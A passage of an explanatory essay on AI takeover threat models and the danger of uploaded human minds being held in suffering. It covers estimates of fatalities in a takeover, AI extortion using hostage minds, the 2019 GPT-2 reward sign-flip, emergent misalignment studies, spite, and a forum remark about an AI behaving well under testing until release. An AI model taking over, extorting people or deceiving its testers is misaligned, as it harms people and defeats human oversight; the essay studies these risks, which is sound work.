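The British philosopher David Papineau rejects the step from "I will not experience death" to "I should not expect to die". In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, he answers a similar argument by another philosopher, Peter J. Lewis, but notes that David Lewis reasons the same way. Before the hour starts, half the intensity of the future lies in branches where you are dead. A survivor can later be certain of having survived, but that gives you no reason to be certain now. A branch still matters even if it contains no experience of yours. If a future in which you live is good, one in which you don't is worse, and a sensible choice has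 to consider both. In a separate reply to the lecture, *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), Papineau argues that many-worlds theory also has a coherent account of probability, which David Lewis had denied.

*Expecting Immortality* describes a case in which one of the people you split into wakes, sees a bullet coming and dies. Part of your expectation should then be of seeing the bullet, and nothing after it. An expectation can therefore include a life that stops, without including any experience of being dead.

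*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the other side by separating the question "What should I expect to happen?", which covers every branch, including those in which you die, from "Where should I expect to find myself?", which covers only the branches in which you survive. On Parfit's view, an instant quantum death only means having one fewer successor. The paper concedes that which question a person should care about may be a matter of preference, and it considers only deaths that nobody notices coming. Few human deaths are like that, but a digital mind could be deleted that way between two steps of its program.

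Papineau's position seems better for deciding what to do, because the second question leaves out how much of the future contains them, which people do care about. The disagreement also matters less for exit than it first appears. Suppose deletion fails in one branch in a million, by intensity. Lewis's reasoning would give the captive no comfort, since she could expect only to find herself still there. But both sides agree that her suffering would continue in a millionth of the future instead of all of it, so anyone else who cares about her has good reason to want the deletion to go ahead.

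### Moral concern without identity

None of these theories makes the upload's pain less real. A reconstruction that only believes it is the woman can suffer as much as one that continues her life. Olson would say the upload's pain belongs to somebody new, Lewis would say it belongs to somebody who once shared the woman's thoughts, and Parfit would say that whose pain it is matters less than people suppose. If the upload is conscious, a controller who torments it does the same wrong in every case, and a bystander has the same reason to stop the torment.

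The theories affect how much of her own comfort the woman should give up to avoid the risk, and someone unsure which theory is true can reasonably be somewhat afraid. But she can't dismiss the danger by deciding that the upload would be someone else. She would then be helping to create another person who might be trapped, and she would be responsible for that risk, much as a parent is responsible for exposing a child to a known danger. She would also have no right to accept the risk on the upload's behalf, because she may sign away some of her own protections in the scanning contract but not another person's.

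## Reasons an indifferent AI might keep or simulate human minds

Writers on AI risk have proposed several reasons why an AI with little or no interest in people might keep or simulate human minds. The AI might care about humans very slightly, or expect to trade them to someone who cares more. It might want to predict people, study them or experiment on them. It might use them as hostages, or have a goal that depends on human approval. Having a reason to keep minds doesn't necessarily give the AI a reason to hurt them or to stop them from dying.

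### Why an AI that doesn't care would kill people

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the basic argument for expecting an indifferent AI to kill people in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. Even if it left them alone, the Earth would freeze once the AI surrounded the Sun with energy collectors. People who have built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. The remaining horses are kept because some people enjoy having them around.

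*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage would not protect humanity, just as it did not stop people from sending horses to glue factories. Under this law, even a country that is worse at making everything can gain by trading with a more productive one, so some people hope that trade would keep humanity safe. Soares's essay explains that a capable enough AI could instead take a person apart and build a better trading partner from the same atoms.

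Soares and Yudkowsky later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the alternatives to the chance that a genius doctor will save someone who drinks poison but leave him paralysed. They don't rule such outcomes out, but they don't want them to distract from the main danger.

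In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. The main saving is time, because keeping the Earth fit for people might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. Even a very weak preference about whether people live or die would therefore matter more than the resources. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well.

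Christiano therefore put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover closer to 50 per cent than to 99. He thought conflict was more likely than indifference to cause them. An AI competing with a rival might seize whatever it could, and a weak AI might have to kill people to be sure of winning.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt developed this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would use more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth.

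On those figures, keeping people as uploads could take as little as a thousandth of the resources needed to keep their bodies alive. But Greenblatt has also called uploads "barely cheaper", because the AI would lose most from the delay while it rounds people up, whether into shelters or scanners. An AI that cared at all about people's wishes would therefore save very little by uploading them against their will. Forced uploading would appeal mainly to an AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources but not a billionth.

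To illustrate how slight concern might work, a reader of the Redwood Research post imagines an AI that scores −1 for each living person it kills, +10 for each star it gives to humans and +1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing 8 billion people would lower its score as much as losing 8 million stars, so it would readily wait a month to spare them. But it would never give them a star, because it would lose 1,000 points to gain 10. People would survive with whatever took the AI the fewest resources to provide.

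Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail at about 20 per cent, because the AI might be impatient, be in an industrial race with other AIs, or never get round to such a minor task. That leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises the figure to about 75 per cent to allow for AIs that care much more or have no wish to expand quickly.

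In the other 25 per cent of cases, industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, and in 15 per cent it kills everyone. Greenblatt adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction from AIs that actively want people dead, and a further 5 per cent chance that the takeover itself kills everyone if expansion does not. His total for extinction, given a takeover, is about 25 per cent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die anyway, so the expected share of people killed is:

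0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

These figures are guesses, and Greenblatt has revised his substantially. In a comment under Soares's earlier essay, he gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, then revised it to about 20 per cent. Greenblatt considers the slight concern 85 per cent likely, but the reader who used the example of the stars gave it only 10 to 15 per cent.

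Greenblatt's figures also don't separate captivity from death. In the Redwood Research post, he counts a person as dead if an AI uploads them without consent and they would object on reflection, even if only to what happens afterwards. If an AI scanned everyone by force and kept them in misery, he would call that extinction. He leaves out simulated people who aren't derived from anyone now living. In a footnote he accepts that fates worse than death are possible, but he gives no separate probability for them.

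John Clark Levin replied in 2026 that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. He compares this to airline accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share. Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die if an AI takes over. But his worst category combines extinction with a future in which an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in "zoo-like conditions". Combining them hardly changes the death count, but it doesn't distinguish extinction from the outcome in which people might be unable to die.

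### Soares's reply

In his reply to Greenblatt, Soares stressed their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humanity, at best, as something like zoo animals. He then reduced Greenblatt's case to the possibilities that the AI might care a little about people or might make backups of them to sell to aliens.

Soares thinks an AI's other preferences would distort any weak preference it had about humans. Keeping existing people around probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy the distorted preference, and if it were, they might not enjoy it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) compares this to how people treat nature. Many people want to preserve it, but given the power, they might remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might make similar changes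 to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that values "free people getting what they want" and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, and people might destroy themselves as a result. It might satisfy their spite and desire for revenge along with their kinder wishes. In one example, the AI decides that bodies take up too much matter, so it digitises everyone's brain, puts the uploads in a simulated world and leaves them alone. The first uploads to master that world rule it as dictators until the stars die out.

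Yudkowsky and Soares say these are examples, not predictions. The last one still shows how an AI with no cruel intentions could make inescapable captivity possible. It would provide the hardware and protect it for billions of years, while humans inflicted the cruelty. An AI that left people alone out of respect for their freedom might refuse to intervene.

Another critic of Greenblatt questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about people would devote any resources to them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than devoting 1 per cent of the basket to apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a universe with people in it but value an extra galaxy far more. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different attitude, a willingness to make small sacrifices for the sake of beings who already exist. Most people wouldn't wipe out an inhabited planet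 to gain a galaxy, even if they could put the galaxy to good use. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't share this reluctance.

The disagreement is about what kind of values training produces, and neither side has direct evidence about a superintelligence. Soares's argument makes it less likely that an AI would let people live decent lives. It makes extinction more likely, but also futures in which an AI keeps people after changing them or their surroundings in ways they would hate.

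### Selling minds to someone who cares

Greenblatt gives two reasons an AI might be slightly motivated to keep people alive: trade and the AI's own concern for them. He attributes about 60 per cent of his confidence to the first and 40 per cent to the second, though he isn't sure of the split. In the simplest kind of trade, the AI could keep people, or scans of their brains, to sell if it met aliens who value human beings. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Soares agreed that this was plausible.

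A stranger version is *acausal trade*, in which the two sides never communicate, but each predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. For example, a distant civilisation might use some of its resources to advance the goals of AIs that spare the species they defeat. An AI that could predict this would have a reason to spare humans.

Soares has worked out roughly what such an arrangement could pay. Imagine many civilisations that would each spend a millionth of their resources on insuring one another against a hostile AI. If only one in a thousand survives to pay, and distance, fees and competing offers reduce the value of the payment by another factor of 1,000, the amount available for humanity is:

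10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

By Greenblatt's figures, a trillionth of the universe's resources would be about enough to keep people as uploads, but might not be enough to keep their bodies.

Soares doubts that the payments would be even that large. Civilisations similar to ours might fail for the same reasons, leaving few survivors to pay for the rest. Others might make the AI better offers. A distant civilisation would also struggle to work out which of the doomed species it could imagine had really existed, and so which AIs to pay. Greenblatt answers that the price is so low that a tiny fraction of all civilisations could cover it, if each spent a meaningful share of its wealth.

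Christiano suggests that survivors could also run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward those that behave kindly. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation might then be kind as a precaution. Soares objects that an AI could probably tell. There are vastly more plausible worlds than real ones, so any particular world the survivors simulated would probably not match the AI's own.

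Soares also calls the sale of stored minds an exotic case that resembles death. The AI might sell several copies of the same person. The copies might not run until billions of years later, in an alien zoo, and the aliens might alter them first. He considers this a tangent when warning people about AI.

For anyone worried about captivity, these details matter more than whether the word "death" applies. A buyer who pays more for living humans than for scans would probably care how they lived, but a buyer could also want specimens, entertainment or research subjects. The AI selling the minds has no reason to ask what a buyer wants them for, unless another customer would pay it to choose carefully. It would want the minds undamaged until the sale, so it would prevent them from deleting themselves. After the sale, the buyer would decide whether they could leave.

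### What each motive would lead to

Concern and trade are both reasons for an AI to keep human-derived minds, but neither requires it to make them suffer. The other proposed motives differ on both points.

| Motive | Does it favour preserving human minds? | Does it favour suffering? | Does it favour denying exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight concern for humans | Yes, as bodies or uploads | No, though distorted concern might cause it | Only if the AI values people's survival above their wishes |
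| Trade with those who value humans | Yes, perhaps as stored scans | No, unless a buyer wants it | Until the sale, when the buyer takes over |
| Simulation to predict or study people | Human-like minds, seldom particular people | No, but realistic simulations would include it | Only while a simulation is running |
| Experiments | Yes, perhaps a small sample | For some experiments | During an experiment, and saved copies could restart it |
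| Hostages for extortion | Yes, if the target cares about humans | Yes, to demonstrate or carry out a threat | Yes |
| A goal that refers to human approval | Something that approves, perhaps not conscious | No | Yes, unless a replacement would do |

**Prediction and study.** An AI still competing with people might simulate them to learn how they would react to its plans. That use would mostly end once people had no power left. It also might not require conscious simulations, since an AI could often predict a crowd's behavior from statistics.

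A longer-lasting reason is to learn about other civilisations. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might simulate the history of life on Earth many times to estimate how often intelligent species arise, and therefore whether to expect others in space. These simulations could contain huge numbers of suffering animals and people. But the AI would not need to copy anyone now alive, so nearly all the victims would be new digital minds. The AI would also learn less from each run than from the one before.

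**Experiments.** An AI that wanted to know how human brains work would find uploads convenient, because it could start the same person from the same saved state a thousand times and change one thing on each run. Most questions about memory or perception can be answered without causing pain, but some other questions can't be, such as what a person will give up to make pain stop. An AI might want to know that if it expected to bargain with aliens that had evolved the way humans did.

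This is speculation about the curiosity of a mind that doesn't exist. A superintelligence might also be able to answer its questions from the structure of a brain without running it. If it did run experiments, it would have no reason to continue them once it had results. The greater danger to the subject is the saved copy left by a finished experiment, which the AI could use again when it thought of another question.

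**Human approval.** Developers train many AI systems to produce answers that people rate highly, and an AI might come to want the approval for its own sake. The Redwood Research post mentions an AI that rewires everyone's brains to approve of it, which Greenblatt thinks unlikely. He expects an AI that reflected on its goals would usually settle on something less specific than the mental states of the people alive at the time. The reader who gave the example of the stars thinks that if an AI still had any goal about humans after a takeover, the likely result would be crude simulated humans constantly praising it.

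An AI like this would want its admirers to last, and would stop them from leaving if it couldn't easily replace them. It would have no reason to make them miserable, and if it counted only the words of praise, it might have no reason to make them happy either. A suffering mind that could say only "amazing work" would then score as well as a contented one. But the most efficient way to produce endless praise would probably be a program too simple to feel anything, with no human mind involved.

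### Storing a mind and running it

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* is a post that offers a future AI reasons to preserve humanity. One reader, replying in the role of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with squiggles, said it would probably keep humans "in some form" until it was sure they were useless, because keeping them would take few resources and they might turn out to help. Another reader worried that arguments of this kind replace a risk of extinction with a risk of suffering, since they give the AI no reason to provide lives worth living.

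Keeping a human mind takes the fewest resources if it is stored as a scan and never run. Such a scan has no experiences, so it can't suffer, and Greenblatt agrees that an upload that stays paused forever is effectively dead. But he expects that an AI with uploads would run them if it had any motive to, because this would take so few resources compared with what a spacefaring AI would have.

The same reasoning applies to bad motives. If slight kindness is enough for an AI to run a comfortable virtual world, slight curiosity is enough for it to run experiments, and slight dislike is enough for it to do something worse. Christiano's argument allows for this, since he says that tiny preferences in either direction would outweigh the resources at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote to the page on whether AIs would care that if an AI picked up a little concern for every idea in its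 training data, with no bias towards the things people speak well of, it would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven. Training data and developers' efforts probably do create some bias towards kindness, but nobody knows how much of it would survive in a superintelligence.

An AI can also store a mind long before anyone decides how to treat it. It might save everyone's brain scan for a harmless reason, then change its goals or lose the archive to a rival. With enough backup copies, the scans could last for millions of years, and the people in them would have no say in who eventually ran them.

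### Why a threat works only on someone who cares

Extortion is the one motive on the list that needs suffering, or at least the prospect of it. Let *w* be how much the target of a threat would give to prevent the suffering if it were certain to happen, *q* the chance that the extortionist would really carry out the threat, and *x* the price. Looking only at this one encounter, the target does better to pay if:

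q × w > x

For an AI that is indifferent to suffering, *w* is zero, so nobody gains anything by threatening it with the creation of suffering. The natural targets are agents with good values, such as a humane government, an AI that shares human values, or compassionate aliens. For this reason, Sotala and Gloor warn against making the reduction of suffering an AI's fallback goal, the simple goal it would pursue if its main goal failed. If there were several superintelligences, the others could coerce that AI by creating suffering. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI with no detailed description of human values would be harder to extort, which is an extra advantage of Yudkowsky's proposal to keep AI designs far from any that could produce fates worse than death.

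Human-derived minds are more useful to an extortionist than novel digital minds only if the target cares about humans in particular, or about certain individuals. A government, for example, might give up a great deal to protect uploads of its own citizens. If the target cares about all suffering equally, the extortionist can design novel minds as hostages without scanning anyone.

The hope that aliens would trade resources for humanity's survival carries the risk of extortion. If a powerful buyer wants humans to fare well, an AI that holds human minds can ask for resources in return for treating them well or for not hurting them. Whether this is a trade or a threat depends on what the AI would have done if the buyer didn't exist. If it would have deleted the minds, an offer to keep them alive is a trade, because the buyer gets something it wouldn't otherwise have had. The offer is a threat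 if the AI would hurt them only because the buyer is watching.

### When an extortionist would carry out a threat

Once the target has refused, hurting the hostages uses up resources and brings in no payment. An extortionist that cared only about this one payment would have no reason to go through with it, and a target that understood this would ignore the threat. There are several reasons why it might do so anyway:

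- It may have committed itself in advance, for example by changing its own program in a way that the target can inspect.
- It may want a reputation that will frighten later targets.
- It may hurt some hostages before making any demand, to show what it can do.
- It may be acting for someone else, who pays it to execute the threat. Greenblatt mentions this case, and thinks that threats would be likely to lead to outcomes worse than death.

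Whether committing to a threat is profitable depends on its cost and on how often targets give in. If carrying it out costs *c*, the demand is worth *x* and the target pays with probability *s*, the extortionist expects to profit when:

s × x > (1 − s) × c

Suppose the demand is worth 1,000 times *c*, the cost of making the hostages suffer. The threat is then profitable if more than one target in 1,001 pays. If an extortionist made 1,000 such threats and two targets paid, it would collect 2,000*c* and spend 998*c* making hostages suffer in the other 998 cases, for a profit of 1,002*c*. Cheap computing makes this problem worse because it lowers *c*.

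Targets can protect themselves by always refusing, provided that extortionists know they will. Soares applies this reasoning to AIs, arguing that nobody has a reason to threaten an agent that would ignore the threat. But as the example shows, a policy of refusing does little good if even a few targets in a thousand break it and the extortionist can't tell which. It also doesn't deter an extortionist that commits itself before finding out how the target will respond. Two superintelligences might avoid these problems if they could examine each other's programs, but humans negotiating with an AI couldn't prove in this way that they would refuse.

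Christiano expects that threats might play a part during a takeover. A weak AI could threaten people to make them back down, and might carry out some threats to show that it was serious. Its victims would mostly be living people, unless uploads already existed. It would need no more hostages once it had won, so holding them longer would require a continuing conflict with someone who still cared about them.

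An extortionist would refuse to let a hostage die, and payment might not free the hostage. Unlike a kidnapper, an AI that hands over an uploaded mind can keep a copy, and the payer may have no way to check. The AI could then use the copy to demand payment again. A target that expected this would be less willing to pay, which would make such threats less profitable.

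## Reversed goals and hostile behaviour in trained AI systems

A controller with a reversed goal, or one that valued misery for its own sake, would keep minds because they suffered, whereas an indifferent AI would keep them only while they were useful. In 2019 a programming error reversed the goal of a real AI system, and researchers have since found that training a language model on one narrow bad habit can make it hostile on unrelated subjects. Because these systems only wrote text, they can show how a hostile motive might arise but not what a controller would do with it over centuries.

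### How close a good goal is to its opposite

Yudkowsky argues that a small change would turn an AI built to pursue human values into one that works against them. An AI that maximises V, the function that captures what people care about, needs the same knowledge of people as one that maximises −V, and the two could run almost the same program. The first AI must be able to recognise the worst outcomes to avoid them, and an error in the sign of its goal would make it use that ability to bring them about.

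One possible safeguard is a decoy, W, which gives a huge penalty to something harmless, such as a sheet of paper with a particular string of characters. The AI then maximises U = V + W. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of U in the computer's memory, the AI fills the universe with these sheets of paper. Everyone dies, but the AI has no reason to keep anyone in torment. An extortionist would also threaten to make the paper instead of hurting people. The scores below are invented for illustration.

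| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | −U (all reversed) | −V + W (only V reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Empty universe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People in torment | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Universe full of the paper | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | −10,000 |

The decoy works if the error reverses all of U, because the paper then scores highest. But if the error reverses only V, torment scores highest and the decoy has no effect.

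Yudkowsky rejects the simple decoy for a different reason. A capable AI that rewrote its own goal or built a successor would notice that anyone's only reason to make the paper is that the AI's goal names the paper as the worst possible thing. The easiest way to prevent the paper would therefore be to leave W out of the new goal, keeping only V. A better decoy would be an unimportant event that would happen at least once anyway, since deleting W would not prevent it. Engineers would have to set the penalty so that the AI made a small effort to stop the event without neglecting everything else.

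As a deeper remedy, he prefers never to give an early AI a full description of human values, and above all to leave out the parts that identify fates worse than death. Such an AI would carry out specific tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If its goal were reversed, it might still kill everyone, but nothing in the program would single out torment. If people label examples to train the AI, they could label both "dead" and "worse than dead" as "bad".

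Engineers can't keep an AI's design far from one that would cause human extinction, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close in design to one that would destroy it. But most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people, and far fewer would lead it to subject them to lasting torment. Yudkowsky therefore thinks designers can reasonably stay well away from designs that would cause such torment, even if the chance of building one by accident is tiny.

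This safeguard against hostile controllers could create a well-meaning controller that denies exit. A reader pointed out in a comment under his article that such an AI would treat causing extinction and causing something worse as equally bad, and would refuse a severely ill person who begged to die, because she might one day enjoy life again. Suppose death is worth 0, continued torment −1,000 and recovery 100, and she has a 1 per cent chance of recovering. Her true expected value from staying alive is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −989. An AI that scores torment the same as death calculates 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, so it keeps her alive.

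### Near misses

Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because values are comparisons. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that state with being in pain. The objection is especially strong for language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, including descriptions of torment. A single "bad" label limits what raters teach the model but doesn't remove what it has already learned from that writing. Yudkowsky himself allows that a simple error might still lead such an AI to the true V.

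Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has made a related argument about near misses, in which training almost succeeds. An AI that never learned to care about minds would probably leave none alive to suffer. Even without reversed goals or hostility, an AI that learned that people want to live, but not that they want life to be bearable, might keep them alive in misery and refuse to let them die.

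Partial progress in training could therefore make the future worse. Suppose better methods save ten of every hundred futures from extinction, and eight of those become good futures while two become near misses. If extinction counts as zero, the improvement is worthwhile only if a near miss is less than four times as bad as a good future is good. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torment would reject the improvement at any ratio of good futures to near misses. Nobody knows the real ratio, and most near misses might involve no suffering.

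### The reversed reward at OpenAI

The best-documented sign flip happened during an early attempt to make a language model follow human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from the web. In one task, they wanted it to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. People read four continuations at a time and picked the best. The researchers trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving each continuation a score, r. They then trained GPT-2 to write continuations with high scores.

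A model that chases the score alone soon writes nonsense that happens to please the reward model. One sample consisted of phrases like "easily easily easily!" To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from natural language, known as the KL penalty, so that GPT-2 maximised:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training often writes a continuation that the original would rarely write, π/ρ is large and the continuation loses points.

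A bug introduced while someone was reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward, R, which included a penalty for unnatural text. Reversing all of R would usually produce gibberish, because the penalty becomes a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the penalty separately, so the two reversals cancelled out and unnatural text was still penalised.

| What the error reverses | What the model maximises | Expected result |
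|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent, cheerful text |
| All of R | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| All of R, and the penalty inside it | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Fluent text with the lowest possible score |

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script about the incident, gives this account of the double reversal but notes that OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

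Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the ideal result of such training, in which the model writes each continuation with probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). Suppose the original model was equally likely to write two continuations, which score +1 and −1, and β is 0.5. Correct training makes the better one e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the worse one, and the bug reverses that ratio.

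The researchers had told the raters to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reversed model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. In the paper's words, the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Writer explains that the raters' disapproval probably made the problem worse, because each low rating gave the reward model more information about what people disliked, and the bug meant that the model was rewarded for producing it.

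The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it. With a similar mechanism, the raters could have stopped the training that night.

The incident supports Yudkowsky's warning, because the raters' instructions identified a worst category and the reversed model produced text in that category. But "maximally bad" meant lowest on the raters' scale, where OpenAI had ranked explicit text low. The model was not optimising for the cruellest possible story. A reversed AI would aim for torment only if its score tracked people's suffering well. With a crude score, it would produce whatever that score rated lowest.

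A drug-discovery company later tested what would happen if its software rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the software had proposed one of the most potent chemical weapons known and many molecules that it rated as deadlier. Toxicity is much easier to score than human welfare.

### Guesses about a larger reversal

In 2020 people on an online forum discussed whether the same kind of bug could produce a fate worse than death. One participant thought the probability was close to zero because such an outcome required an almost perfect AI with a single flaw. If the AI had a poor description of human values, reversing that description would not yield the worst outcome for humans, and the AI would more likely use people as raw material. If the AI was bad at pursuing goals, it would fail at the reversed goal too. The participant added that developers knew about sign errors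 and were looking for them.

Another participant, who had often made this mistake when training AI systems, said that it usually stopped them from learning anything. This participant gave a chance of under one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed, and would have gone lower except that very small probabilities deserve caution. Looking back, someone else put their estimate before the discussion at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and said that the argument had lowered it to roughly 1 in 30,000.

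These numbers are guesses, and none of them measures the chance of endless captivity. The lowest assumes that an AI starts learning its reversed goal before it knows anything, so people can catch the error while it is still helpless. The participant who gave that estimate thought such a bug would be more plausible in an AI that already knew a lot about the world and was then given an explicit goal, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Developers now usually start with a model trained on a large part of the web, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and train its behaviour afterwards. They still don't give the model an explicit goal to follow literally, so current practice falls between the two cases.

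The more cautious participants worried that a system that keeps learning after its release could reverse its goal if a programmer changed the meaning of a database setting and forgot to update the programs that used it. One person noted that AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself board games, trained in about two hours, so a system might change a great deal before anyone checked it. Another warned that a reversed AI that could tell it was being tested might behave well until its release. Others replied that learning to deceive takes time, and that developers would notice a reversed goal before an AI became that capable.

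One suggestion was to make the sign of the AI's goal irrelevant. In this scheme, U runs from 0 for the worst world to 1 for the best, and X is a trivial switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximises X × U chooses the best world and sets X to 1. If the sign flips, it chooses the same world and sets X to −1. This doesn't protect against every reversal. If someone swaps the labels "good" and "bad" in the training data, the AI learns 1 − U instead of U and chooses the worst world, and the switch doesn't prevent this.

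### Hostility from narrow training

A model can also become hostile without anyone reversing its goal. In *emergent misalignment*, training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident while training a model to write insecure computer code. In their most important control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Since the code barely changed, the difference came from the intention it implied.

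Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking the model questions and having a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values and how coherent it is. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for values and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes nonsense.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) put forward a leading explanation, that the model already contains patterns for imitating unpleasant characters and bad training examples strengthen them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares two accounts of what happens. In the first, the model treats the flawed code as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and it uses the same picture of the author for every subject, so its behaviour changes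 across all of them. In the second, broad hostility is only a by-product of adjusting the model's internal connections to suit the narrow task.

To test this, the researchers examined the model before the harmful training and found a small group of internal patterns that four unrelated subjects shared.

- When they removed these patterns from the model's internal activity throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero.
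- When they added the patterns to a model that had received no harmful training, it became misaligned in up to 45.4 per cent of cases, and more often as the dose increased.
- When they removed the patterns only from the adjustments made during training, nothing changed.

The first two results suggest that the patterns cause the hostility and don't merely accompany it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four models with publicly available weights. Harmful training strengthened patterns related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model raised its misalignment rate to as much as 62 per cent. Adjusting one pattern could also return a hostile model to nearly normal behaviour. When the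 researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

A language model learns from human writing how cruel characters speak and act, and a little training can bring out such a character. This answers part of the question about learning values, but the character comes from fiction and human behaviour, so it resembles a cruel person more than it resembles −V.

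### Doubts about the effect

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment in the same way but found it much more fragile than earlier work had implied. A difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a hostile model almost at once. After evening out the lengths without changing the meaning, the experimenters could repeatedly switch the model between hostile and good behaviour. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment, and suggested that quirks of the data and the tests might explain part of the effect.

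This makes it risky to treat a percentage from one experiment as a property of AI systems in general. It doesn't refute the experiments that switched hostility on and off through internal patterns. Those experiments show that a pattern can control a model's answers, which can be true even if small changes in the training data decide whether the pattern appears.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tracks eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Across eight models and 13 sets of training examples, models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways, which the standard score hides. The paper adds that results from the usual tests depend on a small set of questions and on the choice of judge, and that these tests can count a loss of ability as bad intentions. A clean reversal of V should make a model worse in every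 respect, so these uneven results are a reason not to see emergent misalignment as a sign flip.

### Spite

An AI can talk like a villain without being a cruel controller. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines *spite* as a terminal preference for frustrating other people's preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the AI values the frustration for its own sake. Spite of this kind leads directly to a denial of exit, because the more a captive wanted to die, the more a spiteful controller would want to refuse.

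Macé and colleagues count vengefulness and hostility to particular groups as forms of spite, and suggest two ways training might favour it. Some environments reward hurting others. If a game scores an AI by its lead over a rival, a move that takes one point from the AI and three from the rival increases that lead by two, and an AI that played many such games might come to value the rival's loss for its own sake. Spite can also be useful as a commitment, because a threat is more believable from an AI that would enjoy carrying it out.

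Developers could try to remove such rewards from training. Unusually for a safeguard, this might prevent deliberate cruelty even if they failed to give the AI good values. Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. Their main worry is that rivals might offer worse deals to a well-behaved AI that seemed unlikely to retaliate, but they expect this effect to be small because rivals would know little about the AI's preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the report, says work is still needed on concrete tests for spite and on ways to let an AI deter attackers without teaching it to enjoy revenge.

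### Whether hostility would last

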